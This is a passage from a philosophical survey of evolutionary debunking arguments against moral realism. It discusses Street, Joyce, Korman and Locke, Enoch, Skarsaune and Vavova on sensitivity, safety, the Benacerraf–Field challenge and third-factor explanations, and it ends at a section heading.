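His objection that some of the argument is old is stronger. Suppose a philosopher argues that angels don't exist because we have no need to believe in them, and then argues that a world in which our beliefs track angels is more complicated than one in which they don't. The second argument adds nothing to the first. Similarly, philosophers doubted long before Street's article that moral facts were needed to explain anything or could cause anything. Realists already had replies, good or bad, and evolution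 doesn't weaken those replies.

Artiga mainly argues that the two accounts are compatible, using cockroaches and crickets as an example. These insects have fine hairs at the rear that respond to moving air. When the air moves as it usually does ahead of an approaching predator, nerve cells fire and the insect runs the other way. The firing helps both because it makes the insect run (the adaptive link account) and because it often signals a real predator (the tracking account). A signal that led to no movement would save no insects, and running at random times would save few. So evidence that moral beliefs spread by changing behaviour is not evidence that they failed to track anything.

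He also describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's model, in which the useful behaviour comes first. A nerve signal that happens to accompany some condition gets linked by chance to a movement that is useful in that condition. Selection preserves the link, and only then does the signal come to represent the condition. The signal ends up tracking the condition, but its truth did not help it evolve, because at first it represented nothing and so could not be true or false.

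Artiga claims only that the case against tracking fails, and his insect example shows how much a positive case would need. Biologists can identify what the insect's nerve signal is about, show that it varies with the presence of predators, and explain why running helps when one is near. Anyone who argues that our ancestors tracked moral facts has to identify what corresponds to the predator. For parental duty, the obvious candidates are the child's hunger and its dependence on its parents. If the duty consists in facts like these, an ethical naturalist can say that our ancestors tracked it. A non-naturalist cannot use this explanation so easily, because moral facts that cause nothing would not produce a detectable effect, as a predator does when it moves the air.

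Joyce makes the same demand. According to Sinclair's *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, Joyce's case rests on the claim that nobody has credibly explained how moral facts could have influenced whatever produced our moral judgements. Sinclair thinks that debunking arguments, which use a belief's origins as a reason to stop trusting it, are ineffective against a range of plausible positions on moral truth.

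*Social evolution as moral truth tracking in natural law* offers a more positive account, based on selection between groups with different cultures. It argues that the moral rules that help groups succeed are likely to reflect objective moral truths. But slavery can also help one society conquer another, so we still need a reason to think that rules that help a group are right.

Prejudice against outsiders raises a similar problem for any tracking account. Artiga replies that a supporter of tracking can also accept Street's explanation of the prejudice. That seems right, but the supporter then needs a way to tell which evolved leanings track moral truth and which are merely useful. If the only way is to ask which leanings seem right on reflection, the tracking account gives no independent support to the ones that do.

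### Joyce's pill

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Joyce imagines two pills, one that makes people believe Napoleon won at Waterloo and one that makes them believe he lost. You have always believed that he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the second pill. Your belief is true, and the discovery is no evidence against it, but Joyce thinks you should put the belief on "the dubious list" until you have better evidence. The discovery is a defeater, and he thinks an evolutionary explanation of morality is also a defeater.

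Natural selection differs from the pill in a second way, besides the one Hanson pointed out, and this one is less comfortable for realists. Someone who learns about the pill can check their belief in a history book. If evolution gave everyone their moral sense, then it also shaped the author of every book about right and wrong, so no book can serve as an independent check.

Harvard's *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout, sets out an earlier version of Joyce's argument in steps. We evolved to make moral judgements because doing so helped our ancestors to reproduce. It would have helped them even if the judgements had not been true. We would therefore have evolved to make them whether or not they were true, and so they are unjustified. The second step is essential, because we presumably evolved to make mathematical judgements for their usefulness too, and nobody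 would conclude from this alone that their truth was irrelevant.

Joyce illustrates the last step with the example of John, who is paranoid about Sally. He believes she is out to get him and would believe it whatever she did. Once his psychiatrist tells us this, we have no reason to take John's word about Sally, though she may still be plotting against him.

Koon (2021) observes in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* that Street and Joyce both think our moral beliefs are unjustified if moral realism is true. They draw different conclusions. Street thinks many of our value judgements are justified, so she rejects realism and holds that value depends on our attitudes. Joyce thinks moral judgements claim to describe facts independent of our attitudes, and concludes that we have no justification for them. A realist who is confident that she knows cruelty is wrong can instead conclude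 that the debunking argument contains a mistake, but she then has to find it.

In the earlier version, Joyce went further and argued that moral judgements are probably false. Harvard's handout objects that he supported this with a form of Harman's argument, which, if it worked, would establish the conclusion without appealing to evolution.

### Whether the argument proves too much

The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* restates the argument as one about truth-tracking. On this version, an evolutionary origin discredits a belief only if evolution shaped the way we form such beliefs for reasons that plausibly had nothing to do with their truth, and if we have no independent reason to think the results are reliable.

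This version of the argument depends less on biology. *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* criticises debunkers for relying on a story about how our moral faculties might have arisen, and recommends a better-supported kind of debunking argument. Joyce himself has since written that the evolutionary part is not strictly necessary. A purely cultural explanation would work just as well, provided it made no reference to moral truth.

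The Humanist's essay also presents Joyce's target as a better one than Street's. Street's argument is about the content of our values, so a realist might find some moral beliefs that evolution did little to shape. Joyce's is about the capacity to think in moral terms at all, which every moral belief requires. But people can use an ability for purposes unrelated to its origin. If counting had evolved to help people share food, that would be no reason to doubt a proof about prime numbers.

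Guzmán (2026) argues that neither Street nor Joyce has adequately supported the inference from how a belief originated to the conclusion that it is unjustified. One gap in the inference, between the history of a population and the beliefs of an individual, is close to the one Hanson identified. Another is that beliefs about mathematics and logic, according to Guzmán, could also have been useful without tracking truth. Debunkers must then either explain why their argument threatens only moral beliefs or accept a general scepticism that would undermine their own reasoning.

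Mathematics is a hard case. Suppose a man sees three lions enter a cave and two come out. If he concludes that the cave is empty, he may be eaten. We use arithmetic to explain why he would have done better to subtract correctly, but we don't seem to need any moral claim to explain why it helped to care for one's children. This supports Harman's contrast. However, the danger comes from the remaining lion, not from a number, so it isn't obvious that the truth of arithmetic explains anything here that the lion's presence doesn't.

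The Humanist answers the charge that the debunking argument proves too much by asking, in each area, whether we have an independent reason to trust our faculties. For perception, the essay cites successful predictions and actions. If another area lacks such support, its beliefs may be as open to doubt as moral ones, and debunkers should accept that.

This answer is only partly convincing, because people use perception to find out whether their predictions came true. Still, when perception fails a test, the failure can be hard to ignore. Someone who misjudges the depth of a river gets wet whatever she believed about it. Other people may object to someone's false moral beliefs, or she may notice that her beliefs conflict with one another, but it is difficult to think of anything that would correct her in the way that getting wet does.

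## What would stop a true moral belief from being knowledge

Even if nothing would correct people's moral beliefs when they were false, some of those beliefs might be true. A debunker therefore needs a principle that explains why true beliefs with such a history would not be knowledge. Philosophers have mainly used four, each of which gives a condition that a person must meet in order to know some claim, *p*:

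1. *Sensitivity*: if *p* had been false, she would not have believed it.
2. *Safety*: she could not easily have been wrong about whether *p*.
3. *No unexplained coincidence*: it is not an unexplained coincidence that the faculties behind her belief are reliable.
4. *Explanatory link*: the fact that *p* helps to explain her belief, or her belief helps to explain the fact, as when a patient's confidence that she will recover helps her to recover.

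Morton's *Can Theists Avoid Epistemological Objections to Moral (and Normative) Realism?* sets out arguments against moral realism from sensitivity, safety and coincidence. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, think the explanatory link matters more than any of these.

The stopped clock does not help us choose between them, because everything goes wrong at once. Someone who looks at it at ten past four, when it happens to show that time, would have believed it was ten past four whatever the time was. She could easily have looked five minutes later and been wrong. The match is a coincidence, and the time of day does not explain where the hands are. We need other cases to find out which failure deprives her of knowledge.

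A debunker also has to show why a belief that fails a condition on knowledge should be doubted. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, proposes that if a belief lacks something that knowledge requires, a person who learns that it is lacking is no longer justified in holding the belief.

### If the belief had been false

Morton shows how a debunker can use sensitivity. The belief that parents ought to care for their children would have been just as useful if it had been false, so it seems people would have held it anyway.

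To assess this, we have to imagine how the belief could have been false. Korman and Locke describe a reply realists can give about a similar belief, that feeding one's children is good. That belief might have been false if parents tended to overfeed their children dangerously, so that feeding them was best left to nannies. But people would have noticed, and would not have thought it good for parents to feed their children. The belief therefore passes the test, much as the bystander's belief about the burning cat passed Sturgeon's.

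This reply assumes that harming children is bad, and the dispute over whether a realist may assume such things belongs in the discussion of third-factor explanations. The reply also does not help with the most basic moral claims, such as the claim that torturing people for fun is wrong. Most realists think this claim is necessarily true, meaning that it is true in every possible world. On a standard account, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is true in no possible world, the statement holds trivially, because no world could make it false. So the belief about torture is sensitive, but only because every belief in a necessary truth is.

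Korman and Locke use the example of Lois to show that trivial sensitivity does little to support a belief. Lois has a powerful intuition that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Then she learns that a hypnotist gave her the intuition after tossing a coin to decide whether to make her believe the claim or deny it. She should obviously stop believing it, even though she might reason that the claim is true, that mathematical truths are necessary, and that her belief is therefore trivially sensitive.

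Some philosophers, including Korman and Locke, reject the standard account and think that statements about impossible situations can be false. We could then ask what people would have believed if, impossibly, torture for fun had been fine and everything else had stayed the same. Presumably they would still have condemned it, so the belief would fail the test. But it is hard to know how much weight to give a verdict about an impossible situation.

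Failing the test may not matter much either. Lutz describes Bill, who tends to overestimate heights by several inches. Bill sees a 40-foot flagpole and judges that it is more than 10 feet tall, which he clearly knows. The smallest change that would make his belief false is for the pole to be just under 10 feet tall, and he would then still have judged it to be more than 10. His belief is insensitive, but only because he would have made a mistake about a much shorter pole.

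### Whether people could easily have been wrong

Philosophers define safety in more than one way, and the difference matters for necessary truths. On Morton's version, a belief fails if it is false in most of the nearby possible worlds in which the person holds it. A necessary truth is false in no possible world, so Lois's belief would pass. Korman and Locke's version, listed above, gives the better result that her belief fails. The coin could easily have landed the other way, and she would then have been wrong about whether the claim was true.

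On this better version, a belief in a necessary moral truth is safe unless people could easily have believed the opposite. Darwin's example of the hive bees is supposed to show that they could. In *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism*, Cutter doubts that it does, although he thinks naturalists who are moral realists do face a problem of coincidence. He argues that if our biology had been different, some moral truths might have been different too. Parents in a species with enormous litters could do little for each child, and would plausibly owe each one less. The underlying duty to meet the needs of those one has created could still be the same for every species.

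Cutter admits that this does not justify what the bees do, since killing one's brothers would presumably be wrong for any creature intelligent enough to make moral judgements. Humans do look lucky in that respect, but he is not convinced that their tendencies are better overall than those of most other animals. He cites the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who holds that people have usually seen nothing wrong with killing the inhabitants of a territory they wanted. If so, our moral beliefs may owe more to culture than to luck in the tendencies we inherited.

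Cutter thinks the history of culture may give the debunker a better argument than the history of our species. Someone who now believes that slavery is wrong would probably not have believed it if she had grown up in a slave-owning family in ancient Athens. She could not easily have been born there, but on most accounts of safety, how a person formed her belief also matters. If she absorbed it from those around her, she used a method that has often led people to accept slavery. If she listened to what enslaved people said about their lives and thought about it carefully, her method looks much safer. There is no agreed way to choose between such descriptions of her method, a difficulty known as the generality problem.

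Moral beliefs are therefore unlikely to be all safe or all unsafe. The belief that torture for fun is wrong is probably safer than the belief that slavery is wrong, though Roman crowds did cheer deaths in the arena. A moral belief that someone picked up from her friends last year may not be safe at all.

Lutz also argues that a person can know something without being safe from error. Suppose a hacker is about to empty your bank account and leave a false balance on the website, but he wins the lottery and abandons the plan. You then log on and read your true balance. Lutz thinks you know how much money you have, although you could very easily have been wrong. This example is less clear than the flagpole case, and some people will feel that you were too lucky to know.

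### A different kind of possibility

The replies so far depend on moral truths being necessary. Some philosophers object that this is the wrong kind of necessity. A claim is *metaphysically* possible if things really could have been that way, and *epistemically* possible for a person if their evidence does not rule it out. The evening star and the morning star are both the planet Venus, so they could not have been two things. But Babylonian astronomers who had not yet discovered this had good reason to think they might be two.

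A debunker who uses epistemic possibility asks what people believe if morality *is* different from what they think, which the non-moral evidence leaves open, rather than what they would have believed if it had been different. Cutter lists some conceivable duties of parents to their children: to care for them, to kill them, to live between seven and nine miles away from them, or to surround them with a circle of leaves. Evolution tends to make creatures believe in very few of these. If one of the others is the real duty, the biological explanation of our beliefs could be exactly the same, and we would have missed it.

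Cutter supports this with the example of a teacher who agrees with the philosopher Spinoza that nothing could have been otherwise. Two of her students hand in identical essays. Even though she believes each essay had to contain exactly the words it does, she should still suspect that the students did not work independently.

The example is a good one, but Cutter himself doubts that the comparison can be made exact. We have some idea of how unlikely it is that two students would write the same essay by chance, but it is unclear how to estimate, before considering anyone's moral intuitions, the probability that parents should surround their children with leaves. If people can tell by thinking about it that they should not harm others, then that principle was never just one of thousands of equally likely options. A debunker who treats it as one has already assumed that intuition is not evidence.

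### The same problem about numbers

Long before Street wrote about evolution, philosophers worried about how anyone could know mathematics. Lutz sets out an argument that Paul Benacerraf published in 1973:

1. A person knows that *p* only if there is a suitable causal connection between the fact that *p* and her belief.
2. If numbers are abstract objects that exist independently of us, mathematical facts have no causal connection with anything.
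3. So if numbers are such objects, nobody knows any mathematics.

Benacerraf offered the argument as a puzzle and did not accept its conclusion. Few philosophers now accept the argument's first premise, partly because people know about future events, which cannot have caused their beliefs.

Hartry Field restated the problem in the 1980s without the causal requirement. Mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true, and someone who thinks numbers are abstract objects should be able to explain why. Field compared such a person to someone who claims to have mostly true beliefs about a remote village in Nepal, although nothing connects those beliefs with what happens there. We would accept this claim only as a last resort. Clarke-Doane notes that philosophers now also raise this problem, usually called the Benacerraf–Field challenge, about ethics and about what is possible.

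The condition about unexplained coincidence comes from Field's version. Lutz thinks that version is the wrong way to attack moral *knowledge*. Someone who believes dozens of conspiracy theories about Kennedy's assassination may be wrong about most of what happened and still know that Kennedy was shot. So a person can know one thing about a subject without being reliable about the subject as a whole. For Lutz, an unexplained match between beliefs and facts is a weakness in a theory, like any other striking pattern the theory cannot explain. That seems right about Field's version, but the weakness is still serious, because anyone who says that most people are right about morality should have some idea why they are.

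An explanatory link between facts and beliefs doesn't rule out a coincidence. Cutter imagines someone who guesses the combination of a vault and reads the secret documents inside. The documents explain her beliefs about them, but it was an extraordinary coincidence that she got in. Similarly, even if people could perceive moral facts directly once they had the right feelings, it might be luck that evolution gave them those feelings.

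### Whether arithmetic stands or falls with ethics

Mathematics is a useful test because hardly anyone doubts that two and two make four. This belief is trivially sensitive if arithmetical truths are necessary. It is probably safe, since a society that got such sums wrong would soon run into trouble. But if numbers are abstract objects that cause nothing, the belief seems to have no explanatory link with the facts. A moral realist can therefore use arithmetic to argue that knowledge does not need such a link.

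Debunkers usually reply with cases like the lions in the cave, where subtracting correctly helped people survive. Clarke-Doane has argued that this contrast between arithmetic and morality fails. We can describe the danger without numbers by saying that a lion went in, then a different one, then one different from both, and not all of them came out. Correct subtraction helped because it accompanied a true belief about lions, just as a belief in parental duty helped because it accompanied feeding children.

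Debunkers may also say that science depends on mathematics but not on ethics. This could give us a reason to believe in numbers, but Field asked for an explanation of why our beliefs about them are accurate. Agreement among mathematicians isn't decisive either. They mostly agree about what follows from a set of axioms but have disagreed about which axioms to accept, as people disagree about basic moral principles.

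There are better reasons to separate morality from mathematics. In *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, Schechter describes a view on which every consistent mathematical theory is true of some part of mathematical reality. If that is correct, mathematicians can hardly go wrong, because any consistent theory they choose will describe something. The moral equivalent would be much harder to accept. Suppose a society thinks that causing pointless suffering is wrong except on Tuesdays. On this view, its members would be right about what *they* call "wrong", but a realist wants to say that they are mistaken about how to treat people on Tuesdays.

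Arithmetic and ethics may also differ in the concepts involved. Lutz suggests that we can know some truths without experience because they concern relations between our own ideas, which are part of our minds and so can help to explain what we think. Someone who says that there are married bachelors has misunderstood a concept, whereas someone who says that killing is good seems to understand the words but to be morally confused. If arithmetic is like the truth that bachelors are unmarried and ethics is not, Lutz's account allows for knowledge of arithmetic but not of ethics. But it is far from obvious that all of mathematics concerns relations between ideas.

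If a strict demand for an explanatory link rules out knowledge of moral facts that cause nothing, it therefore seems to rule out knowledge of abstract numbers too. Korman and Locke accept this, and hold that the usual attempts to defend mathematical knowledge without a link fail for the same reasons as similar defenses of moral knowledge. Anyone who agrees with them can still keep knowledge of arithmetic, though not necessarily of ethics, by denying that numbers are abstract objects. A moral realist who finds that unacceptable has a good reason to doubt the demand.

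### Neora and the goblins

Clarke-Doane defends a principle that would defeat most debunking arguments. According to the version in *Modal Security* (2019), which he wrote with Dan Baras, evidence can undermine a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. If this is right, the lack of an explanatory link between our moral beliefs and the moral facts does not by itself undermine those beliefs. Korman and Locke reject the principle and offer cases in which a person believes she could not easily have been wrong but should still give up her belief.

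In one case, Neora believes in an all-powerful deity because it seems clearly true to her. She then learns that she lives in a computer simulation. Its designers found that they could produce conscious minds only by programming them to believe in such a deity, and the deity, if there is one, played no part in this. Neora can reason that nothing could easily have prevented an all-powerful being from existing. She also could not easily have lacked the belief, because without it the simulation would have broken down and she would not have existed. So her belief is safe as far as she can tell, but it would be irrational for her to keep it.

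Cutter reports a similar case from the philosopher Dustin Crummett that is closer to morality. All goblins have a strong intuition that there necessarily exists a Judge who rewards the good and punishes the bad after death. The Judge did not create the world and does nothing else in it. The goblins know that they have this intuition because they are naturally mischievous and their ancestors could not have cooperated without believing in punishment after death. On their view, the Judge could not have failed to exist, and evolution could not easily have given them a different belief. Even so, it seems they should not believe in the Judge once they accept this history. A non-naturalist who thinks that people believe in moral duties because the belief helped them cooperate appears to be in the same position.

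Clarke-Doane asks how information could oblige us to give up beliefs that we still think were bound to be true. Korman and Locke answer that information can threaten a judgement either by giving evidence that it is false or by taking away the reasons for it. Neora has no evidence that her belief was likely to be false, but her only ground for thinking it was bound to be true is the belief itself, and she has lost her reason to hold that belief.

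This answer is convincing about Neora and the goblins, but the cases may not prove that the missing link is what undermines their beliefs. Apart from their intuitions, the goblins have nothing to rule out the possibility that there is no Judge. So someone who defines safety in terms of epistemic possibility can say that the goblins might well be wrong, and reach the same verdict without mentioning explanation. *Debunking, epistemic achievement, and undermining defeat* raises a different objection to Modal Security. It argues that the principle is false if knowledge is an achievement that depends on the believer's intellectual virtues, because evidence can then undermine a belief without casting doubt on its safety or sensitivity.

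### Tomorrow's sunrise

The explanatory link in the list above cannot be right as stated. Sonny believes that the sun will rise tomorrow. The sunrise does not explain his belief, and his belief will not cause the sunrise, but he is still entitled to the belief. A debunker who relies on explanation needs a condition that allows Sonny's belief without also allowing beliefs about goblins.

Korman and Locke first proposed that some fact on the same subject must be linked to the belief. Sonny's belief that the sun will rise tomorrow meets this condition, because past sunrises help to explain it. But it is hard to decide what a belief is about. Sonny's belief is also about tomorrow, and no fact about tomorrow explains it. Killoren (2021), in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, argues that the proposal is implausible on a narrow reading and does not refute non-naturalists on a wide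 one. Korman and Locke have since abandoned it.

Another idea is to require only that a belief and the fact it concerns have a common explanation. The earlier positions and movements of the sun and the earth help to explain both tomorrow's sunrise and Sonny's belief in it. In *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* (2021), Korman and Locke object that common explanations are too easy to find, since the Big Bang helps to explain everything. They also describe Jack, whose brain a mad scientist has altered so that whenever he hears that a proton has entered a cloud chamber, he believes that there is a streak in it. The scientist knows no physics and just liked the words. The proton explains both the streak and Jack's belief in it, but once Jack learns about the scientist, he should not trust the belief. *Third-Factor Explanations in Epistemological Explanationism* defends the common-explanation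 view against these objections.

On Korman and Locke's final proposal, a person has a defeater for her belief if, given everything else she ought to accept, she is not entitled to think that the facts she treats as reasons for it support it. Sonny's reasons are past sunrises, and these do support his belief. Nysha, by contrast, believes that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia because she read it in a book. When she learns that the author made everything up, the book no longer supports her belief, even if there are monarchs there.

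The proposal does not mention explanation, but Korman and Locke think it includes an explanatory condition, because a person can treat a fact as a reason only if the fact helps to explain her belief. Suppose Edmund's mother tells him that it froze last night. She thinks she is lying, but by chance it did freeze. Edmund concludes that there is ice on the pond. He is responding to what his mother said and not to the frost, so he is not treating the fact that it froze as a reason.

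The implications for morality are less clear. Someone who condemns the burning of a cat treats the cat's pain as a reason, and the pain does help to explain her belief. But in Korman and Locke's strict sense, the pain supports the belief only together with the principle that causing needless pain is wrong. If she accepts this principle because it seems true, a debunker will say that the seeming is like Nysha's book, since evolution or culture would have produced it whether or not the principle was true. A realist who thinks people can grasp moral truths directly will say that she is responding to the truth itself. Korman and Locke's condition shows where the debunker and the realist disagree, but we need a further argument to decide which of them is right.

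### Whether the argument undermines itself

All these principles are about what people know or ought to believe. Evolution and culture presumably influenced people's ideas about that too. Korman points out that philosophers have used arguments of the same form against realism about reasons for belief, and about causation, chance and ordinary objects such as trees.

This suggests a quick reply to the debunker. If her argument undermines beliefs about right and wrong, it also undermines beliefs about what counts as good evidence. Nobody should then accept the principle about evidence that her argument relies on, so the argument fails.

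Koon (2024) gives several answers in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*. One is that we know much less about how standards of evidence evolved than about how morality did. But Koon does not want to rely on this answer for long, because a similar debunking argument might eventually work against standards of evidence too. They may have evolved because they helped our ancestors form true beliefs about their surroundings, or because they helped members of a group agree. In either case, they would not have evolved to reveal independent truths about what justifies a belief.

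Koon's main answer uses an invented drug called Stopsucarin, which distorts a person's reasoning about all questions of what one ought to do or believe, without making them feel confused. Eric forms opinions on several difficult moral questions and then discovers that he has taken the drug. It seems obvious that he should stop trusting those opinions. But by the reasoning of the quick reply, he should keep them, because the drug also affects his judgement about evidence, so he cannot trust the principle that tells him to give them up. Koon thinks this is absurd, because finding that he cannot trust his judgement about evidence either gives Eric even more reason to suspend judgement about everything the drug affects.

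Koon is right that a second doubt does not cancel the first. But Eric can wait for the drug to wear off, or ask someone who has not taken it. If evolution has put all human standards of evidence in doubt, there is nobody else to ask, and people could not even be confident that they ought to suspend judgement. A realist may reasonably take this as a sign that the debunker's principle is wrong, since she is probably less confident of any principle about the origins of beliefs than she is that some beliefs are better supported than others.

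Koon's last answer is that most debunkers are not realists about evidence. Street, for example, thinks that standards of evidence depend on our attitudes, as she thinks values do. If they do, it is no mystery how we could know them, and she can use them against moral realism without contradicting herself. This defends Street's consistency, but it may not persuade a realist. If someone's attitudes thoroughly endorsed wishful thinking, Street might have to allow that he had good reason to believe whatever pleased him. Many people will find that as hard to accept as the claim that cruelty would be fine if everyone approved of it.

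## Explanations that link survival, moral belief and moral truth

Even if the debunker's standards of evidence are as open to doubt as everyone's moral beliefs, that does not explain how people know right from wrong. Many atheist realists try to explain this. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that moral facts don't cause moral beliefs and that selection did not favour moral beliefs for being true. But they deny that beliefs and facts could then match only by luck.

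In a *third-factor explanation* of moral knowledge, one thing, such as survival, explains both why people hold their moral beliefs and why those beliefs tend to be true. Similarly, low air pressure explains both a falling barometer and rain, although neither causes the other.

The comparison is not exact, because low pressure causes rain but survival does not cause moral facts. Koon follows the philosopher Selim Berker in treating these explanations as claims about *grounding*. One fact grounds another if it makes the other fact hold without causing it. For example, having three straight sides makes a figure a triangle, and a cat's pain might make it wrong to burn the cat.

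### Survival and rights

According to Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, the challenge at its strongest is to explain why our beliefs about what is good or right match the independent truths. His explanation has five steps:

1. Survival, or whatever else selection tends to promote, is at least somewhat good.
2. So acts that promote survival are good in that respect.
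3. Our ancestors were more likely to do such acts if they believed that the acts were good.
4. So selection favoured the belief that acts of this sort are good.
5. By the second step, beliefs of this sort tend to be true.

Suppose people believe it is good to warn their neighbours about leopards. The belief spread because warnings saved lives, including those of relatives and of neighbours who would later return the favour. On this account, warning people is good because it saves lives. Saving lives therefore explains both why people hold the belief and why it is true, and the goodness of the warning doesn't have to cause anything.

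Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony. The phrase comes from Leibniz, who thought that mind and body never affect each other but agree because God made them to run in step, like two well-made clocks. Enoch's version does not involve God. Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, points out that it still contains a coincidence, which Enoch admits. Selection promotes survival, and survival happens to be good, but selection does not promote it *because* it is good. This is at least a smaller coincidence than hundreds of moral beliefs each matching the moral truth by luck.

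On Enoch's account, the match can be rough, because selection only has to give people starting points that are right often enough for reflection to improve them. The account best supports beliefs that things like food, safety and the care of children are good in some respect. It offers much less support for beliefs about what to do when these goods conflict. For example, selection favours the survival of a person's own relatives, and a raid on the next valley might help them survive. Enoch's premise implies that the raid is good in one respect, but it doesn't settle whether the raid is right.

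A related explanation assumes only that people have reason to do some things, whatever those things are, and not that survival is good in itself. The dead can't do those things, so people usually have reason to stay alive. This would be true even in the imaginary world where all that matters is the number of paperclips, because only the living can make paperclips. But people there who cherished their own lives would be wrong about why their lives mattered and about most other moral questions. This explanation therefore needs a weaker assumption than Enoch's but accounts for less moral knowledge.

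A creature needs fairly advanced mental abilities to believe that it has a right not to be injured. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg argues that having these abilities, or others closely linked to them, is enough to give a creature such rights. On his account, the abilities that lead people to believe they have rights also guarantee that the belief is true.

If the premise is correct, the match is very close, but it covers only a small part of morality. It does not show that people have special duties to their friends, that cruelty to animals is wrong or that a generous life is better than a greedy one. It is also better at explaining why people are right about their own rights than how they could recognise the rights of others, which slave owners denied while believing in their own.

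### Pleasure and pain

Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* connects selection with value through pleasure. Individuals who enjoyed nourishing food, sex and seeing their children do well pursued these things more eagerly and left more offspring. People tend to think that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, many of these judgements are true. By making food pleasant, selection made eating good for our ancestors in this way and led them to think so, rather than leading them to discover that it was good already. That pleasure itself is good has to be an independent truth, which selection did not create.

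Skarsaune does not simply assume that pleasure is good. He argues by cases:

- If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, selection has pushed many of our value judgements towards the truth.
- If not, many or most of our value judgements are false whatever theory we hold. We would be wrong, for example, to think that we have a reason to take an aspirin for a headache or to have an anaesthetic before root-canal surgery.

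In the second case, he thinks, it is no objection to realism that it implies widespread error, because the error would be real.

This argument does not help someone who wants to know which case she is in. Someone who has taken Joyce's pill can correctly say that her belief about Waterloo is true if Napoleon lost and false if he won, but that gives her no reason to keep it. The argument is stronger against Street's claim that, if realism is true, most of our value judgements are *probably* false. A realist who is almost certain that pain is bad can reject that claim, unless learning about evolution should make her less certain.

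Skarsaune thinks this account covers the judgements that selection has influenced most, such as those about health, happiness, sex and social standing. Other evolved tendencies may mislead people, but they seem easier to resist. For example, Christian ethics rejects repaying harm with harm, and most people Skarsaune knows reject giving outsiders lower moral status.

However, much of this knowledge concerns what is good *for* a person. An egoist could agree that pain is bad for whoever feels it and still deny that other people's pain gives him any reason to act. Skarsaune argues that if pain were not bad for the sufferer, it would be hard to see how it could be bad in a way that gives everyone a reason to prevent it. That is plausible, but a moral realist needs the reverse, that pain gives everyone such a reason *because* it is bad for the sufferer. So the account does more to explain how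 people know what makes their own lives go well than how they know what they owe to others.

Street anticipated an appeal to pain and argued that realists are not entitled to it. A sensation that nobody minded would not be pain, she says, so the badness of pain depends on our attitudes. Skarsaune replies that she equates disliking a sensation with judging it to be bad, though an animal with no concepts can dislike a burn. Realists such as Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel claim that pain is bad whatever anyone judges about it, not that it would be bad if it didn't hurt. This reply seems right, since realists have always been able to say that torture is wrong because of what the victim feels.

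### Assuming what is in doubt

Each explanation starts from a claim about value, and the debunker asks how the realist knows it. Enoch says that the value of survival is hard to deny. Lenman replies that we would find it hard to deny, given how we evolved: "we would, wouldn't we?" Enoch also argues that survival is good for the creature that survives, and that what is good for someone is closely connected with what is good. But the second of these claims is also about value, so the debunker can ask how the realist knows that too.

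Koon illustrates the worry with an invented species. Explorers from Earth meet the Transarcturians, who are almost exactly like us but refuse to enter certain forests. It seems obvious to the Transarcturians that the forests are forbidden, though they don't think the forests are dangerous, and their philosophers debate whether the duty to stay out has exceptions. The explorers find lead under the forests and infer that the ground was once radioactive. The radiation would have caused mutations in eggs and sperm, so selection favoured individuals with an inborn sense that they must keep away. Koon thinks the Transarcturians should stop trusting this sense once they learn where it came from, and most readers will probably agree.

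But a Transarcturian philosopher could give a third-factor explanation too. She could say that it is at least somewhat wrong to enter ground that was once radioactive, and that selection kept her ancestors off such ground by making them believe it was forbidden, so their beliefs tended to be true. Her explanation has the same structure as Enoch's, yet it should not reassure her. The goblins who evolved to believe in a Judge could give a similar explanation.

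Enoch's premise is far more plausible to us than hers, but a debunker will say that hers is just as plausible to the Transarcturians, and for the same sort of reason. Theists may face a similar charge if they have to rely on their own ideas of goodness to say what a good God would want people to know.

### Whether a debunker can avoid moral premises

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova replies that the debunker is asking for something nobody could provide. Suppose someone asked you for a reason to trust your senses that did not rely on any of them. You can check your eyes against your ears, but if you set aside all your senses, you have nothing to check them with. You would also have to set aside biology, and with it the evolutionary argument. The philosopher Folke Tersman similarly argues that if a realist may not use any moral belief to defend the reliability of moral beliefs,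 the same rule will lead to scepticism about much else.

Vavova distinguishes two principles that a debunker might use. According to the first, people should give up a belief unless they have an independent reason to think it is true. This principle leads to general scepticism even without any claims about evolution. According to the second, people should give up a belief if they have a good independent reason to think it is mistaken. Vavova accepts the second principle, which requires the debunker to produce evidence of error.

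The debunker has to show that useful moral beliefs and true ones differ. Most of us think they do. For example, suspicion of people who look different may have helped our ancestors survive, but racial discrimination is wrong. However, the belief that discrimination is wrong is itself a moral belief. If the debunker may use it, the realist may use the belief that pain is bad. If neither may use any moral belief, then for all they know morality could be about anything, and they can't say how likely useful beliefs are to be true. Vavova develops this dilemma further in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*.

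Vavova thinks the origins of beliefs sometimes matter. Studies have found that people who compare otherwise identical CVs tend to prefer those with stereotypically white names. An employer who learns this has good reason to doubt her own rankings, because she can still rely on her belief that a candidate's name has nothing to do with how well the candidate would do the job. If an argument challenges all her moral beliefs at once, she has nothing similar to rely on. Vavova thinks disagreement works in the same way. Disagreeing about abortion with a friend who shares your other moral views is more worrying than disagreeing with a psychopath who shares none of them.

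As Koon notes, the philosopher Roger White goes further and holds that facts about our evolutionary past can never affect whether our beliefs are justified. In favour of this view, people don't usually treat their own beliefs as evidence. Someone who condemns torture is thinking about the victim's agony, which is just as real whatever explains the belief that torture is wrong. This point helps more with particular judgements than with the principle that agony matters, for which she may have no ground except that it seems true. The case of the Transarcturians also makes it hard to accept that evolutionary history is *never* relevant.

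### Geese and a broken metronome

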